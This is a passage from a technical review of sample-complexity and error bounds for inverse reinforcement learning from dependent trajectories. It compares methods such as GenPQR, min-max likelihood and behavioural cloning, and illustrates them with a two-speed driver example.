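The lower bound has the same powers of N, λ, |A| and κ as the stated upper bound. The abstract of the paper's first version called the rates minimax optimal, meaning that no method could improve on them in the worst case. But that version's lower bound applied to independent draws from the long-run distribution and to the error at a single state-action pair. Although the revised lower bound covers whole trajectories and the average error, the revised abstract no longer calls the rates optimal and mentions only a lower bound for rewards with a fixed shaping function.

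The more cautious wording is justified because the lower bound has N where the upper bound has N/τ_mix. The mixing time drops out when the proof sums the divergences over steps. Given the state, each of the expert's choices is a fresh random draw, so N steps provide N draws however slowly the state changes. A lower bound that includes τ_mix would need a process that can stay away from part of the state space for a long time. For linear regression, *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (2020) uses a chain that may stay in its starting state for the whole record.

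The lower bound's assumptions rule out such a process because they require the transition density between any two states, under any action, to be at least some constant q_min > 0. We can therefore treat each step as drawing the next state uniformly from the cube, independently of the past, with probability q_min. After k steps, the total variation distance to the long-run distribution is at most (1 − q_min)^k, so the chain mixes quickly unless q_min is tiny.

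The constant in the lower bound is proportional to q_min, so a small q_min weakens the bound. A mixing time of 100 steps is possible only if q_min is below 0.014. The lower bound is then smaller by a factor of at least 70 than for states drawn independently and uniformly, while for d = 4 and ν = 2 the upper bound is ten times as large. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound therefore grows by a factor of more than 700. The bounds establish the best exponent of N for processes that mix quickly, but leave open how much extra data a slowly mixing process needs.

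The other difference is the reward being estimated. The lower bound uses the same shaping function f for every expert in the family, and the learner may know f, so only λ log π has to be learned. In the canonical reward, f changes with the policy. The projection that defines the canonical reward can also bring two rewards closer together, so a lower bound for λ log π does not automatically hold for the canonical reward.

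It does carry over in one case, when actions have no effect on the next state, as on a road where speed makes no difference to the traffic ahead. Every shaping term is then a function of the state alone, so the canonical reward equals the action values plus a function of the state. If we take any estimate of the canonical reward and subtract its average over actions in each state, we get an estimate of the bumps with no larger error, when all states and actions are weighted equally. The rest of the proof is unchanged. If actions affect the next state, the shaping term can differ between actions and may cancel part of a bump. A general proof would have to show that enough of the bumps remains.

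## Recovering the reward when the dynamics are unknown

Recovering a reward requires some knowledge of how actions change the state, as well as a good estimate of the expert policy. Every reward that explains a policy π has the form λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s')|s,a], where the last term averages f over the next state. The error bound that Belomestny and colleagues prove for the canonical reward requires these dynamics to be known exactly.

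The two-speed driver shows how much the recovered reward depends on the dynamics. We can remove the ambiguity in the reward by setting the reward for driving slowly to zero on either kind of road. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, driving fast then earns 0.871 on a clear road and −0.515 in dense traffic. If a second driver has the same policy but speed has no effect on the traffic ahead, the actions differ only in their immediate reward, so driving fast earns log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 on a clear road and log(0.5/0.5) = 0 in dense traffic. Both drivers choose each speed with probability 0.5 in dense traffic, but the second does so because he is indifferent to speed, while the first dislikes driving fast there and does it to reach clear road.

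With two road conditions, the observer can estimate the transition probabilities by counting. A record of 10,000 minutes contains about 1,250 slow minutes on a clear road, enough to estimate the chance that the next minute is clear with a standard error of 0.014. Counting fails when the state consists of twenty continuous measurements. But the formula uses only the average of f over the next state, so the observer can avoid the much harder problem of estimating the whole transition density in twenty dimensions.

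### Why one next state is not enough

The canonical reward uses the f that minimises the mean square of λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s')|s,a]. Replacing E[f(s')|s,a] with the value of f at the observed next state adds γ² times the average variance of f(s') given the current state and action to this objective, because squaring a noisy quantity adds its variance. The extra term favours an f that varies little between states.

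For the driver, the correct f is 0.28 higher on a clear road than on a dense one. The tempting objective gives a difference of 0.13, and the resulting reward has a root mean square error of about 0.05 however long the record is. The error would disappear if the observer could see two independent next states for each recorded state and action, so this is called the double-sampling problem. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) solve it in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* by training a second function to predict the value of the next state.

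Belomestny and colleagues also add unknowns. They write f as a weighted sum of p chosen basis functions of the state, such as polynomials or splines. They then approximate the transition operator, which turns f into E[f(s')|s,a], by projecting both its input and its output onto these functions, with a separate copy of the basis for each action. This is a Galerkin approximation, a standard way to reduce an equation about functions to a finite set of linear equations.

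The linear equations for the weights still contain products of two conditional averages, which the method separates by adding auxiliary unknowns. One group of these unknowns, for example, is the coefficients of a linear regression of f(s') on the current state and action. A single recorded transition then gives an unbiased estimate of most of the system's coefficients. The rest depend on the expert's average of each basis function over the actions in a state. That average is unknown, so the method uses the learned policy's average instead. For the driver, with one indicator function for each road condition, the system has 12 unknowns, two of which are the values of f.

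The method solves the system by stochastic approximation, making one pass through the record and updating every unknown after each transition. The weights of f take smaller steps than the auxiliary unknowns, so the auxiliary regressions can track the current f (hence "two-timescale"). The step sizes shrink like n^(−b) for the weights and n^(−a) for the auxiliary unknowns, with a = 1 − 1/log N and b = 1 − 1/(2 log N). Since N^(1/log N) = e, both step sizes end up within a constant factor of 1/N, and the final error is of order 1/√N. The proof assumes, without showing it, that the constants in the general convergence result stay bounded as a and b approach 1.

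### Four sources of error

The final theorem bounds the root mean square distance between the computed reward and the canonical one by a sum of four terms. The bound on the policy error is E = √Δ + √(ℓGτ_mix/N), where Δ, ℓ and G are as in the theorem for a single trajectory.

| Source of error | Size, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Estimating the policy | λ √ℓ E |
| Replacing the dynamics by p basis functions | λ log(1/p_min) p^(−ν/d) / (1 − γ) |
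| Averaging over the learned policy instead of the expert's | C_p λ log(1/p_min) (E + E²) / (1 − γ)⁴ |
| Stopping after N updates | C′_p log³(4/δ) / √N |

The policy term is the earlier bound, which has no factor of 1/(1 − γ). But with approximate dynamics, the subspace used for the projection is slightly wrong, and this error brings the factor back. If the approximation changes the shaping term Ψf by at most η‖f‖, the relative error is at most η/(1 − γ), because ‖Ψf‖ ≥ (1 − γ)‖f‖. The exponent ν/d requires transition densities with smoothness ν in both the current and the next state. For ν = 2, halving this term takes four times as many basis functions when d = 4 and 1,024 times as many when d = 20.

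The third term has a very large constant, C_p, which is B¹⁶ divided by the fourth powers of two eigenvalues. B is the greatest length of the vector of basis functions. The eigenvalues are the smallest ones of two matrices of average products of the basis functions, the first averaged over states and the second over state-action pairs. For the driver, B = 1 and the eigenvalues are 0.375 and 0.125, so C_p is about 207,000. Reporting a reward of zero everywhere gives an error of 0.44, and the third term falls below that only after more than 10²⁰ minutes of driving, over ten thousand times the age of the universe. The constant is so large because the proof bounds each matrix inverse separately by its worst case and then multiplies the bounds.

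A richer basis makes this worse. The eigenvalues over states add up to at most B², so the smallest of the p eigenvalues is at most B²/p, or B²/(p|A|) for state-action pairs. C_p is therefore at least p⁸|A|⁴ for every choice of basis. If the policy error falls like 1/√N, with ν = 2 and d = 4, balancing p^(−1/2) against p⁸/√N gives a bound of order N^(−1/34), and halving that bound would take 17 billion times as much data. The rate is still 1/√N when a fixed basis represents the dynamics exactly, as it does for the driver.

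The mixing time enters this theorem through the policy error E, which contains τ_mix/N and appears in two of the terms. The constant C′_p may also depend on the mixing time, since the updates use dependent data, but Belomestny and colleagues do not work out how. The error of a simple average along the chain scales like √(τ_mix/N), so C′_p might grow like √τ_mix. Without a proof of that, N/τ_mix is the effective sample size for the policy but not necessarily for the computed reward.

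The theorem also requires a second expert trajectory of length N, independent of the one used to estimate the policy, so that the proof can treat the learned policy as fixed during the updates. Two segments of one long trajectory, separated by a gap, would work nearly as well. In the driver example, Yu's lemma implies that a 20-minute gap would add about one in a million to the failure probability.

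### Fixing the average reward in each state

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts from a different canonical reward, one that is easier to compute. The user supplies a reference policy π_0 and a function g, and requires the average reward under π_0 to equal g(s) in every state:

Σ_a π_0(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

If π_0 always picks the same action, this fixes the reward of that action, which economists call an anchor. John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines is an early example. A uniform π_0 fixes the unweighted average reward across actions. If a separate dataset records outcomes under the expert's own policy, such as patients' results under standard care, π_0 can be that policy and a regression can estimate g.

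The paper's method is called GenPQR, for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. With λ = 1, let Q solve

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ_a' π_0(a'|s') Q(s',a') | s,a ].

This is the value of taking action a and then following π_0, when the reward is log π − g. The normalised reward is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_a' π_0(a'|s) Q(s,a') + g(s).

Averaging both sides over π_0 gives g(s), as required. Substituting the equation for Q shows that r also belongs to the family of rewards that explain π, with f(s) = −Σ_a π_0(a|s) Q(s,a). No other bounded reward satisfies both conditions.

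If g is correct, so is the recovered reward. Suppose the driver's true reward is the one with f = (5, 0), under which driving slowly earns 1.141 on a clear road and −1.143 on a dense one. An observer who knows these two numbers recovers all four rewards and correctly predicts that the driver would go fast on 40% of clear minutes if speed stopped affecting the traffic. An observer who wrongly sets both numbers to zero predicts 70%, which is slightly closer to the truth than the 78% from the least-squares reward. Neither observer can tell from the data which of them is right.

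To find Q, the method first fits a classifier π̂ to the expert's actions and then uses fitted Q-evaluation, a standard algorithm for estimating the value of a policy from recorded transitions. Starting from Q_0 = 0, round k computes the target

log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_a' π_0(a'|s') Q_(k−1)(s',a')

for every recorded transition, and fits Q_k by regressing the targets on s and a. The next state appears only in the target, so regression averages out its noise and there is no double-sampling problem.

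### Coverage and the discount factor

The paper's Theorem 3 bounds the reward error in terms of the errors in the two steps. Let ‖·‖ be the root mean square over the distribution of recorded state-action pairs, and let Q_π̂ be the exact solution when π̂ replaces π. Then

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ √C_act ( ‖Q̂ − Q_π̂‖ + (1 + γ√C_cov/(1 − γ)) ‖log π̂ − log π‖ ).

The constants measure coverage, meaning how well the recorded data include the states and actions that the reference policy would visit. C_act is the largest ratio of π_0(a|s) to π(a|s). C_cov is C_act times two similar ratios for states. One compares the long-run distribution under π_0 with the recorded states, and the other compares the states that follow recorded actions with the same long-run distribution. The table gives the values for the two-speed driver and the factor by which the bound multiplies an error in log π.

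| Reference policy | C_act | C_cov | Factor on the policy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 5 | 41.7 | 132 |
| Always fast | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| The expert's own policy | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The anchor should therefore be an action that the expert takes often. However, the bound is pessimistic in the driving example. If we use slow driving as the anchor and solve the driver's equations directly, we find that errors in log π grow by a factor of at most 2.1.

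An error in Q that is the same in every state cancels from the reward. Only differences in the error between states affect the reward, and these shrink as the road's condition comes to depend less on its earlier condition. When the driver always goes slowly, a difference in the chance of a clear road is multiplied by 0.4 each minute. The factor 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 is therefore replaced by 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.4), or about 1.6. If the road changed very slowly under the reference policy, the factor would be close to 10. Mixing thus affects how much a policy error is amplified as well as how much data the policy estimate needs, but the amplification depends on how the chain mixes under π_0, not under the expert.

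Theorem 4 adds the errors from K rounds of fitted Q-evaluation. Let e_π² bound the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert to the classifier, and let e_Q² bound the excess risk of each regression. With high probability,

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ √C_act { √C_conc γ^K ‖Q_π̂‖_∞ + κ(ε + e_Q) + √(2/p_min) (1 + κ + γ√C_cov/(1 − γ)) e_π },

where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute value and κ = 1 + γ√C_conc/(1 − γ). C_conc is another coverage constant, no larger than C_cov, for the pairs reached after any number of steps under π_0. The quantity ε is the inherent Bellman error, which is zero if the regression class can represent every target computed with the true policy from a member of the class.

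Cancellation also means that fewer rounds can be enough than the γ^K term suggests. 0.9^K falls below 0.01 only at K = 44, but for the driver with exact regressions, the reward is wrong by only 0.0004 after eight rounds, even though Q is still wrong by about 3.6.

The factor √(2/p_min) makes the bound large when the expert is nearly deterministic. It comes from converting a divergence into a squared error in log π. Belomestny and colleagues use a much tighter inequality for the same conversion, which replaces √(2/p_min) with √(log(1/p_min) + 2). Their inequality applies here without change because it needs only a classifier that gives every action a probability of at least p_min. The factor falls from 4.5 to 2.1 at p_min = 0.1, and from 1,414 to 4.0 at p_min = 10⁻⁶. Rare actions can still make the bound large through C_act, the reciprocal of the anchor's smallest probability.

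### What a proof for one trajectory would need

The paper describes its data as transitions whose states come from a fixed sampling distribution, and adds in one sentence that similar regression bounds hold for mixing trajectories. Much of the argument carries over to that case. Theorem 3 is purely algebraic and holds for any data. The proof of Theorem 4 adds up the failure probabilities of the separate steps, which does not require the steps to be independent. The statistical part of the argument is entirely in the two assumed bounds, e_π and e_Q.

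Belomestny and colleagues' bound for penalised maximum likelihood already gives e_π² of order Δ + ℓGτ_mix/N, provided the sampling distribution is the expert's long-run distribution.

The regressions are harder because each target depends on the classifier and the previous regression, which are estimated from the same record. The target function therefore depends on the same random draws of the next state that the regression is supposed to average out. If the target function were fixed in advance, its noise would be easy to handle, because the next state is a fresh draw given the current state and action, however slowly the chain mixes. Slow mixing would then affect only how well the recorded pairs represent the long-run distribution.

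A proof could handle this with a bound that holds for all possible targets at once, though this would add the log covering numbers of the policy class and the regression class. Alternatively, it could use a separate stretch of the record for each round, with gaps between stretches. The driver's record would be split into nine stretches, one for the classifier and eight for the regressions. Gaps of 20 minutes would add about one in 100,000 to the failure probability. The larger drawback is that each regression would use only a ninth of the data.

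The bounds that the paper cites for dependent data also give a slower rate than the one it states for parametric classes. These bounds, from Mohri and Rostamizadeh, make excess risk fall like one over the square root of the number of blocks. Since e_Q is the square root of an excess risk, it would fall only like one over the fourth root. Leaving out constants, with 10,000 blocks that is 0.1 instead of the 0.01 given by the stated rate. A full proof would need a faster bound that uses the variance of the loss near its minimum, as the chain version of Bernstein's inequality does for the policy. Such a bound is plausible for squared loss and a convex regression class, but no one has yet written it out for this algorithm.

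### Comparison with DeepPQR

GenPQR generalises DeepPQR, which Sinong Geng and colleagues introduced in 2020. DeepPQR requires a fixed anchor action with a known reward. It estimates the anchor's value from the transitions in which the expert chose that action, then fits the reward with another regression. GenPQR uses every transition and needs no regression for the reward.

The paper compares the two methods in a simulated environment with five continuous state variables, five actions and trajectories of ten steps. Both received the same policy estimate, so the comparison isolates the second step. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward over 100 random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

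| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | GenPQR | DeepPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 2.60 ± 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 1.48 ± 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest when few transitions use the anchor action. In the smallest setting, only about 311 of the 2,000 transitions did. When the number of actions rose from 5 to 40 with 2,500 trajectories, the number of anchor transitions fell from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

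A further experiment, with 1,000 trajectories and a common anchor, shows how much each step contributes. Using the logarithm of the estimated policy directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40, and adding GenPQR's second step reduced this to 0.63. Estimating the policy by plain behavioural cloning instead of an adversarial method reduced it further to 0.37.

Adding trajectories that recorded outcomes but not actions also reduced the error. With 20 actions and 5,000 of these additional trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor. Adding only 100 did not reduce the error.

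These results clearly favour GenPQR, but they provide little evidence about dependence or noisy dynamics. The ten-step trajectories are too short to show long memory, and the simulated expert follows the assumed softmax model exactly. The next state is also a deterministic function of the current state and action, except when a trajectory leaves the permitted region and restarts, so double sampling is hardly an issue. Belomestny and colleagues' theorem does not cover this environment, because deterministic transitions have no density.

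### Data assumptions in two related methods

Kang and colleagues estimate the policy and the action values together. Their objective adds the log loss of the expert's actions to the squared error in the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to its reward and the value of the next state. They assume that every state has an anchor action with a known reward, that the expert takes every action with positive probability in the states it reaches, and that the model class contains the true action values. The Bellman term uses only transitions with the anchor action, so here too there is little useful data for that term when the expert rarely takes that action.

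They specify that the expert's optimal policy produces the transitions, but not whether these are independent draws or successive steps of one trajectory. This distinction does not affect their convergence conditions, which concern the objective on a given finite dataset, but it does affect the statistical error, which they put at order 1/√N for N samples. With dependent data, the error would probably depend on an effective sample size smaller than N.

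van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, aim for confidence intervals instead of error bounds. Their targets are single numbers that depend on the reward, such as the value of a different policy or the value the expert could reach with fewer actions available. The intervals have the correct coverage probability as the sample grows, with a width of order 1/√n that no regular estimator can improve on asymptotically. This avoids the enormous constants of the finite-sample theorems, but gives no guarantee at any particular sample size.

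Here n is the number of independent trajectories, all with the same fixed length and distribution. Van der Laan and colleagues also assume positive lower bounds on the action probabilities and transition densities. The bound on the densities implies exponential mixing, by the argument used earlier for the minimax lower bound, so a single long trajectory would contain a great deal of information. Their theory does not use that information, because n counts only trajectories and is 1 for an observer who has just one, however long.

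## Many separate demonstrations, with no mixing assumption

If trajectories are independent of one another, each can count as a single observation, and the steps within it can depend on each other in any way. The trajectories also need not start from the long-run distribution, so a fixed starting point causes no bias. The guarantee then applies to whole trajectories of the recorded length.

### A loss for a whole trajectory

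Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider n independent trajectories of T steps, without discounting and with known dynamics. The reward is θ·φ_t(s,a), a weighted sum of d known features. Write φ(τ) for the feature totals along a trajectory τ, and J(θ) for the best achievable expected total reward under θ, entropy bonus included. The min-max loss is

ℓ(θ;τ) = J(θ) − θ·φ(τ).

The average loss over the data is J(θ) − θ·φ̂, where φ̂ is the mean of the recorded feature totals. This loss is convex because J is a maximum over policies of functions linear in θ. If the minimiser θ̂ is an interior point, the optimal policy for θ̂ has expected feature totals equal to φ̂.

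The loss is closely related to maximum likelihood. The softmax formula gives λ log π_θ(a|s) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')|s,a] − V(s), and adding this up along a trajectory gives

ℓ(θ;τ) + Σ_t δ_t = −λ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

Here δ_t = V(s_(t+1)) − E[V(s')|s_t,a_t] is the deviation of the next state's value from its expectation, and δ_0 is the corresponding deviation for the starting state. These deviations have mean zero, so the two losses have the same population minimisers. The excess risk of the min-max loss is λ times the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole trajectories. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, every δ_t is zero and the two methods agree on every dataset.

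With random transitions they differ, and maximum likelihood over rewards can become non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem in which the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them.

### Why the error falls like 1/n

Let θ* minimise the population loss, let H be the matrix of second derivatives there, and let h_min > 0 be its smallest eigenvalue. Let Σ_E be the covariance matrix of φ(τ) over the expert's trajectories. The effective dimension is

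d* = trace(Σ_E H⁻¹).

Theorem 4.4 states that, for large enough n and with probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C ( d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(h_min n²) ),

where B bounds the length of the feature totals. Weighting by H means that a parameter counts only as far as it affects behaviour. If some direction of θ is pure shaping, its curvature is zero, and the analysis can project it out. Up to constants, the same bound divided by λ limits the excess divergence between trajectories. The class need not contain the expert's reward.

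The data enter the loss only through θ·φ̂, which makes the proof short. Here ‖x‖_A means √(xᵀAx), and φ̄ is the expert's expected feature totals. Since θ̂ and θ* each minimise their own loss, the inner product of θ̂ − θ* with the change in the population gradient between them is at most (θ̂ − θ*)·(φ̂ − φ̄). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_H times ‖φ̂ − φ̄‖_(H⁻¹). The inequality holds for every possible θ̂, so the proof needs no covering number. The proof uses independence only in the next step, where Bernstein's inequality for vectors bounds the second factor by about √(d*/n).

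The loss might still flatten away from θ*, which would let a small error in the features produce a large error in θ. Pseudo-self-concordance rules this out near θ*. Let Z be the sum, along a trajectory, of each action's expected future feature total minus the average of that total over the policy's actions. In any direction ξ, the second derivative of J is E[(ξ·Z)²]/λ and the third is E[(ξ·Z)³]/λ². If the length of Z is at most B_A, the third derivative is at most B_A‖ξ‖/λ times the second. The curvature therefore changes by at most a factor of e when θ moves a distance λ/B_A. Within that range, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_H is at most 1.6 times ‖φ̂ − φ̄‖_(H⁻¹), and squaring this bound gives the 1/n rate.

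The condition on n ensures that θ̂ lands within this range, and it can be very demanding.

### Dependence inside the effective dimension

The theorem contains no mixing coefficient. As in Li and colleagues' bound, correlations between steps enter through the variability of a total, here through Σ_E. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split Σ_E into a part from the expert's choices and a part Σ_dyn from luck in the starting state and the transitions. If the class contains the expert's reward, then

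d* = λd + trace(Σ_dyn H⁻¹).

In this example, roads are clear half the time, and the driver's speed does not affect how the traffic changes. The only feature is 1 for driving fast on a clear road and 0 otherwise, with λ = 1 and θ* = log 4. The driver then goes fast in 80% of clear minutes and 50% of dense ones. The curvature H is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 per minute on every such road. The luck term is 0.8² times the variance of the number of clear minutes, divided by H. The table gives d* and the large-sample standard error of θ̂, √(d*/(nH)), for 1,000 drives.

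| Road | d*, 100-minute drives | d*, 1,000-minute drives | Standard error, 100 minutes | Standard error, 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New condition drawn every minute | 3 | 3 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Switches with probability 0.05 | 35 | 39 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| Never changes during a drive | 201 | 2,001 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

On the road that switches, d* levels off once drives are much longer than the road's memory, so longer drives reduce the error. If the road never changes, d* grows in proportion to T, which cancels the benefit of longer drives.

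Much of this added error comes from the min-max loss. It matches the total number of fast, clear minutes, so a chance excess of clear road can raise the estimated preference for speed. In 100 drives on the switching road, the average could easily be 52 clear minutes per drive instead of 50. If the driver still went fast in 80% of them, the min-max estimate would be 1.60 instead of 1.39. Maximum likelihood uses the proportion of clear minutes spent driving fast, which is still 80%. Its standard error is 0.011 for 1,000 drives of 100 minutes on any of the three roads.

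With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, the luck term disappears. The logarithms of the action probabilities then add up so that the values V cancel between steps, and the probability of a trajectory is

P(τ) = exp((θ·φ(τ) − J(θ))/λ), with J(θ) = λ log Σ_τ exp(θ·φ(τ)/λ).

The expert in effect makes one softmax choice among whole trajectories. Differentiating J twice gives H = Σ_E/λ, so Σ_E H⁻¹ is λ times the identity matrix, with trace λd. An action with lasting effects makes the feature totals vary more, but it also makes behaviour more sensitive to θ, and these two changes cancel exactly. The bound on the excess trajectory divergence is therefore of order d/n, however strongly the steps depend on each other.

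Theorem 4.5 shows that no estimator can do better in this case, up to constants and the confidence term. For any estimator and all large enough n, every neighbourhood of a given parameter contains an expert for which the squared error is at least cλd/n with probability at least one half. The proof places at least 8^d parameters so close together that n trajectories carry too little information to identify the right one. The constant c is about 1/6,900, so the theorem establishes the rate but doesn't determine how many demonstrations are needed.

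When transitions are random, d* can exceed λd, and the bounds no longer match. On the switching road with 100-minute drives, the ratio is 35. Maximum likelihood removes this gap in that example, and its loss is convex because speed does not affect the road. In general, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a likelihood bound with d in place of d*/λ, up to a logarithm, but the non-convex loss may be hard to minimise. It is an open question whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable.

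### What longer demonstrations buy

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, apply the same trajectory-level view to behavioural cloning. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 2 − 2 Σ_τ √(P(τ)P̂(τ)) for trajectory distributions P and P̂ and lies between 0 and 2. If a finite class of M policies contains the expert policy, maximum likelihood gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

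D_H² ≤ 2 log(M/δ)/n.

The bound depends on neither the horizon T nor a mixing time. For the two-speed driver and the 81 candidate policies, the squared distance between the expert's 100-minute drives and the coin-tosser's is 1.89. At δ = 0.05, eight drives bring the bound below 1.89 and rule out the coin-tosser. Those drives total 800 minutes, compared with 250,000 minutes for the block bound.

Foster and colleagues explain that longer drives need not improve the bound, even though they contain more choices, because the steps of a trajectory are dependent. Suppose one drive in 1,000 takes place entirely in dense traffic and the rest on a clear road. With probability 0.37, a set of 1,000 drives contains none in dense traffic, so the learner sees nothing of how the driver behaves there, however long the drives are. A learner who guesses wrongly loses up to T minutes' worth of reward in one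 drive out of 1,000.

If the expert is deterministic and the total reward lies between 0 and R, the learner's expected loss is at most 8R log(2M/δ)/n. With up to one unit of reward per step, this bound grows in proportion to T, whereas the bound from the standard analysis of behavioural cloning grows as T². Foster and colleagues prove that a loss of order T/n is unavoidable in general, even with two states, two candidate policies and a learner who can question the expert during training. These comparisons assume that all steps share one policy class. If the policy can change freely from step to step, log M grows with T and the bound again grows as T².

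Experts who randomise are harder to match, and the leading term of the loss becomes √(σ² log(M/δ)/n), up to a constant, where σ² is the part of the variance of total reward that comes from the expert's choices. If σ² is as large as T², which is possible, longer demonstrations do not reduce the loss per step. But if no action changes the expected future total reward by more than μ, then σ² is at most μ²T, and the leading term per step is of order μ√(log(M/δ)/(nT)), as it would be for nT independent observations. Longer demonstrations therefore help when mistakes are recoverable, even though the Hellinger bound stays the same.

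Foster and colleagues also varied the horizon in experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They rescaled the rewards to remove the effect of length. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss was then about the same at every horizon for the robot and fell slightly at longer horizons for the game.

### A gap in a bound for neural-network rewards

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, combine a mixing assumption with a count of whole demonstrations. They train a reward given by a wide two-layer network, alternating single updates of the value function and the reward. The convergence proof assumes that, under every policy, the state distribution approaches its long-run limit at a geometric rate. That assumption concerns the optimisation, and the statistical bound makes no use of it. The bound says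 that the population log-likelihood of the fitted reward is within ε of the best possible once the number of expert trajectories reaches

2 log(2/δ) / (ε² w² (1 − γ)²),

where w is the width of the network.

The proof sketch does not establish this. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to compare empirical and population likelihood at both the true parameter and the fitted one. This is valid for the true parameter, which does not depend on the data, but not for the fitted parameter, which the learner chose for its high likelihood on those same trajectories. Such selection creates a bias. For example, among 1,000 equally good candidates with independent, roughly normal errors, the one that looks best typically appears about three standard errors better than it is.

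The error bound must hold for all parameters at once. For a linear reward and the min-max loss, Cauchy–Schwarz gives such a bound with no extra complexity term, but a network needs a covering number or a similar measure of complexity. A simple cover of all the weights would add a term that grows with the width. Bounds based on the magnitude of the weights might avoid that growth.

The factor w² is also suspicious. With w = 1,000, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires less than a tenth of one trajectory. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the reward is bounded by a constant, which would not produce this factor.

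The experiments don't rely on the number of trajectories either, since each task had only one expert trajectory. On the simulated one-legged hopper, the method scored an average of 3,263 over three seeds, compared with 3,593 for the expert. One long demonstration can evidently be far more informative than a single observation, but a bound based on the number of trajectories cannot explain why.

### One long record or a thousand short ones

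Suppose an observer can collect 100,000 minutes of data from the switching road, either as one record or as 1,000 independent drives of 100 minutes. The road's mixing time is 14 minutes. The table shows what each result gives with δ = 0.05, and the last row uses the 81 candidate policies.

| Result | One record of 100,000 minutes | 1,000 records of 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Applies with mixing; effective sample size about 760 | Same size, if drives also start in the long-run distribution |
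| Belomestny and colleagues | Applies with mixing; effective sample size about 7,100 | Does not cover resets |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | n = 1, too small for the theorem | n = 1,000, with no mixing assumption |
| Foster and colleagues | Bound exceeds 2, so it is vacuous | Squared Hellinger distance at most 0.015 |

For the short drives, the GAIL bound would need blocks about 131 minutes long, which is longer than a drive. Its nT/ζ is therefore smaller than the number of drives, so counting drives is better.

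With the constants in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof, the single-feature example would need nearly 900,000 drives to satisfy the condition on n. A second version of the theorem has no such condition, but multiplies the bound on the squared error by 160,000 if θ may lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The large-sample formula is far more realistic here because the estimate depends on a simple average of 1,000 independent totals.

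By that formula, the two designs are almost equally accurate. The min-max estimate has a standard error of 0.067 for the short drives and 0.070 for the long record, and maximum likelihood gives 0.011 for both. Their risks differ much more. If the road never changes, only separate drives can show both conditions, but a guarantee from 100-minute drives does not cover conditions that arise only after several hours.

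The entry for the long record is vacuous partly because the Hellinger distance cannot exceed 2, a limit that the underlying argument does not have. A wrong candidate can be chosen over the expert only if its likelihood is at least the expert's, and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most Σ_τ √(P(τ)P̂(τ)). For the two-speed driver and the coin-tosser, that sum shrinks by about 2.8% with each minute of driving. It falls below 0.05/81 after 258 minutes, so a single record of that length is enough to rule out the coin-tosser. If traffic were dense in half of all records and never changed within a record, the sum would never fall below one half, because the two drivers behave identically in dense traffic.

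Independent samples can also come from a simulator that can restart in any state. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use one to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with the expert's behaviour. For finite problems, they prove that the number of simulator calls must grow at least like T³|S||A|(|S| + log(1/δ))/ε², and that sampling all state-action pairs equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. No mixing assumption is needed, because the learner chooses where each sample starts.

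## Must the mixing time divide the sample size?

For a single long trajectory of N recorded steps, the effective sample size is N/τ_mix in Belomestny and colleagues' bound and even smaller in block bounds. The example of the road that switches with probability 0.05 each minute suggests that dividing by the mixing time is necessary for some estimates but not others. Dependence makes the variance of the observed share of clear minutes 19 times as large, but it doesn't reduce the accuracy of the estimated switching probability.

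### Noise that persists

*Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* shows that, for linear regression, whether the mixing time must divide the sample size depends on the noise. The task is to predict a number Y_t from d features of the state of a Markov chain. The noise is the difference between Y_t and the best linear prediction, and has variance σ². If the noise is drawn independently at each step, a suitable method reaches an excess risk of order σ²d/N once the record is long enough, as with independent data. If the noise may depend on the state, no method can guarantee less than a constant times τ_mix σ²d/N. The proof of this lower bound constructs two chains that very probably produce the same record but have different best predictors.

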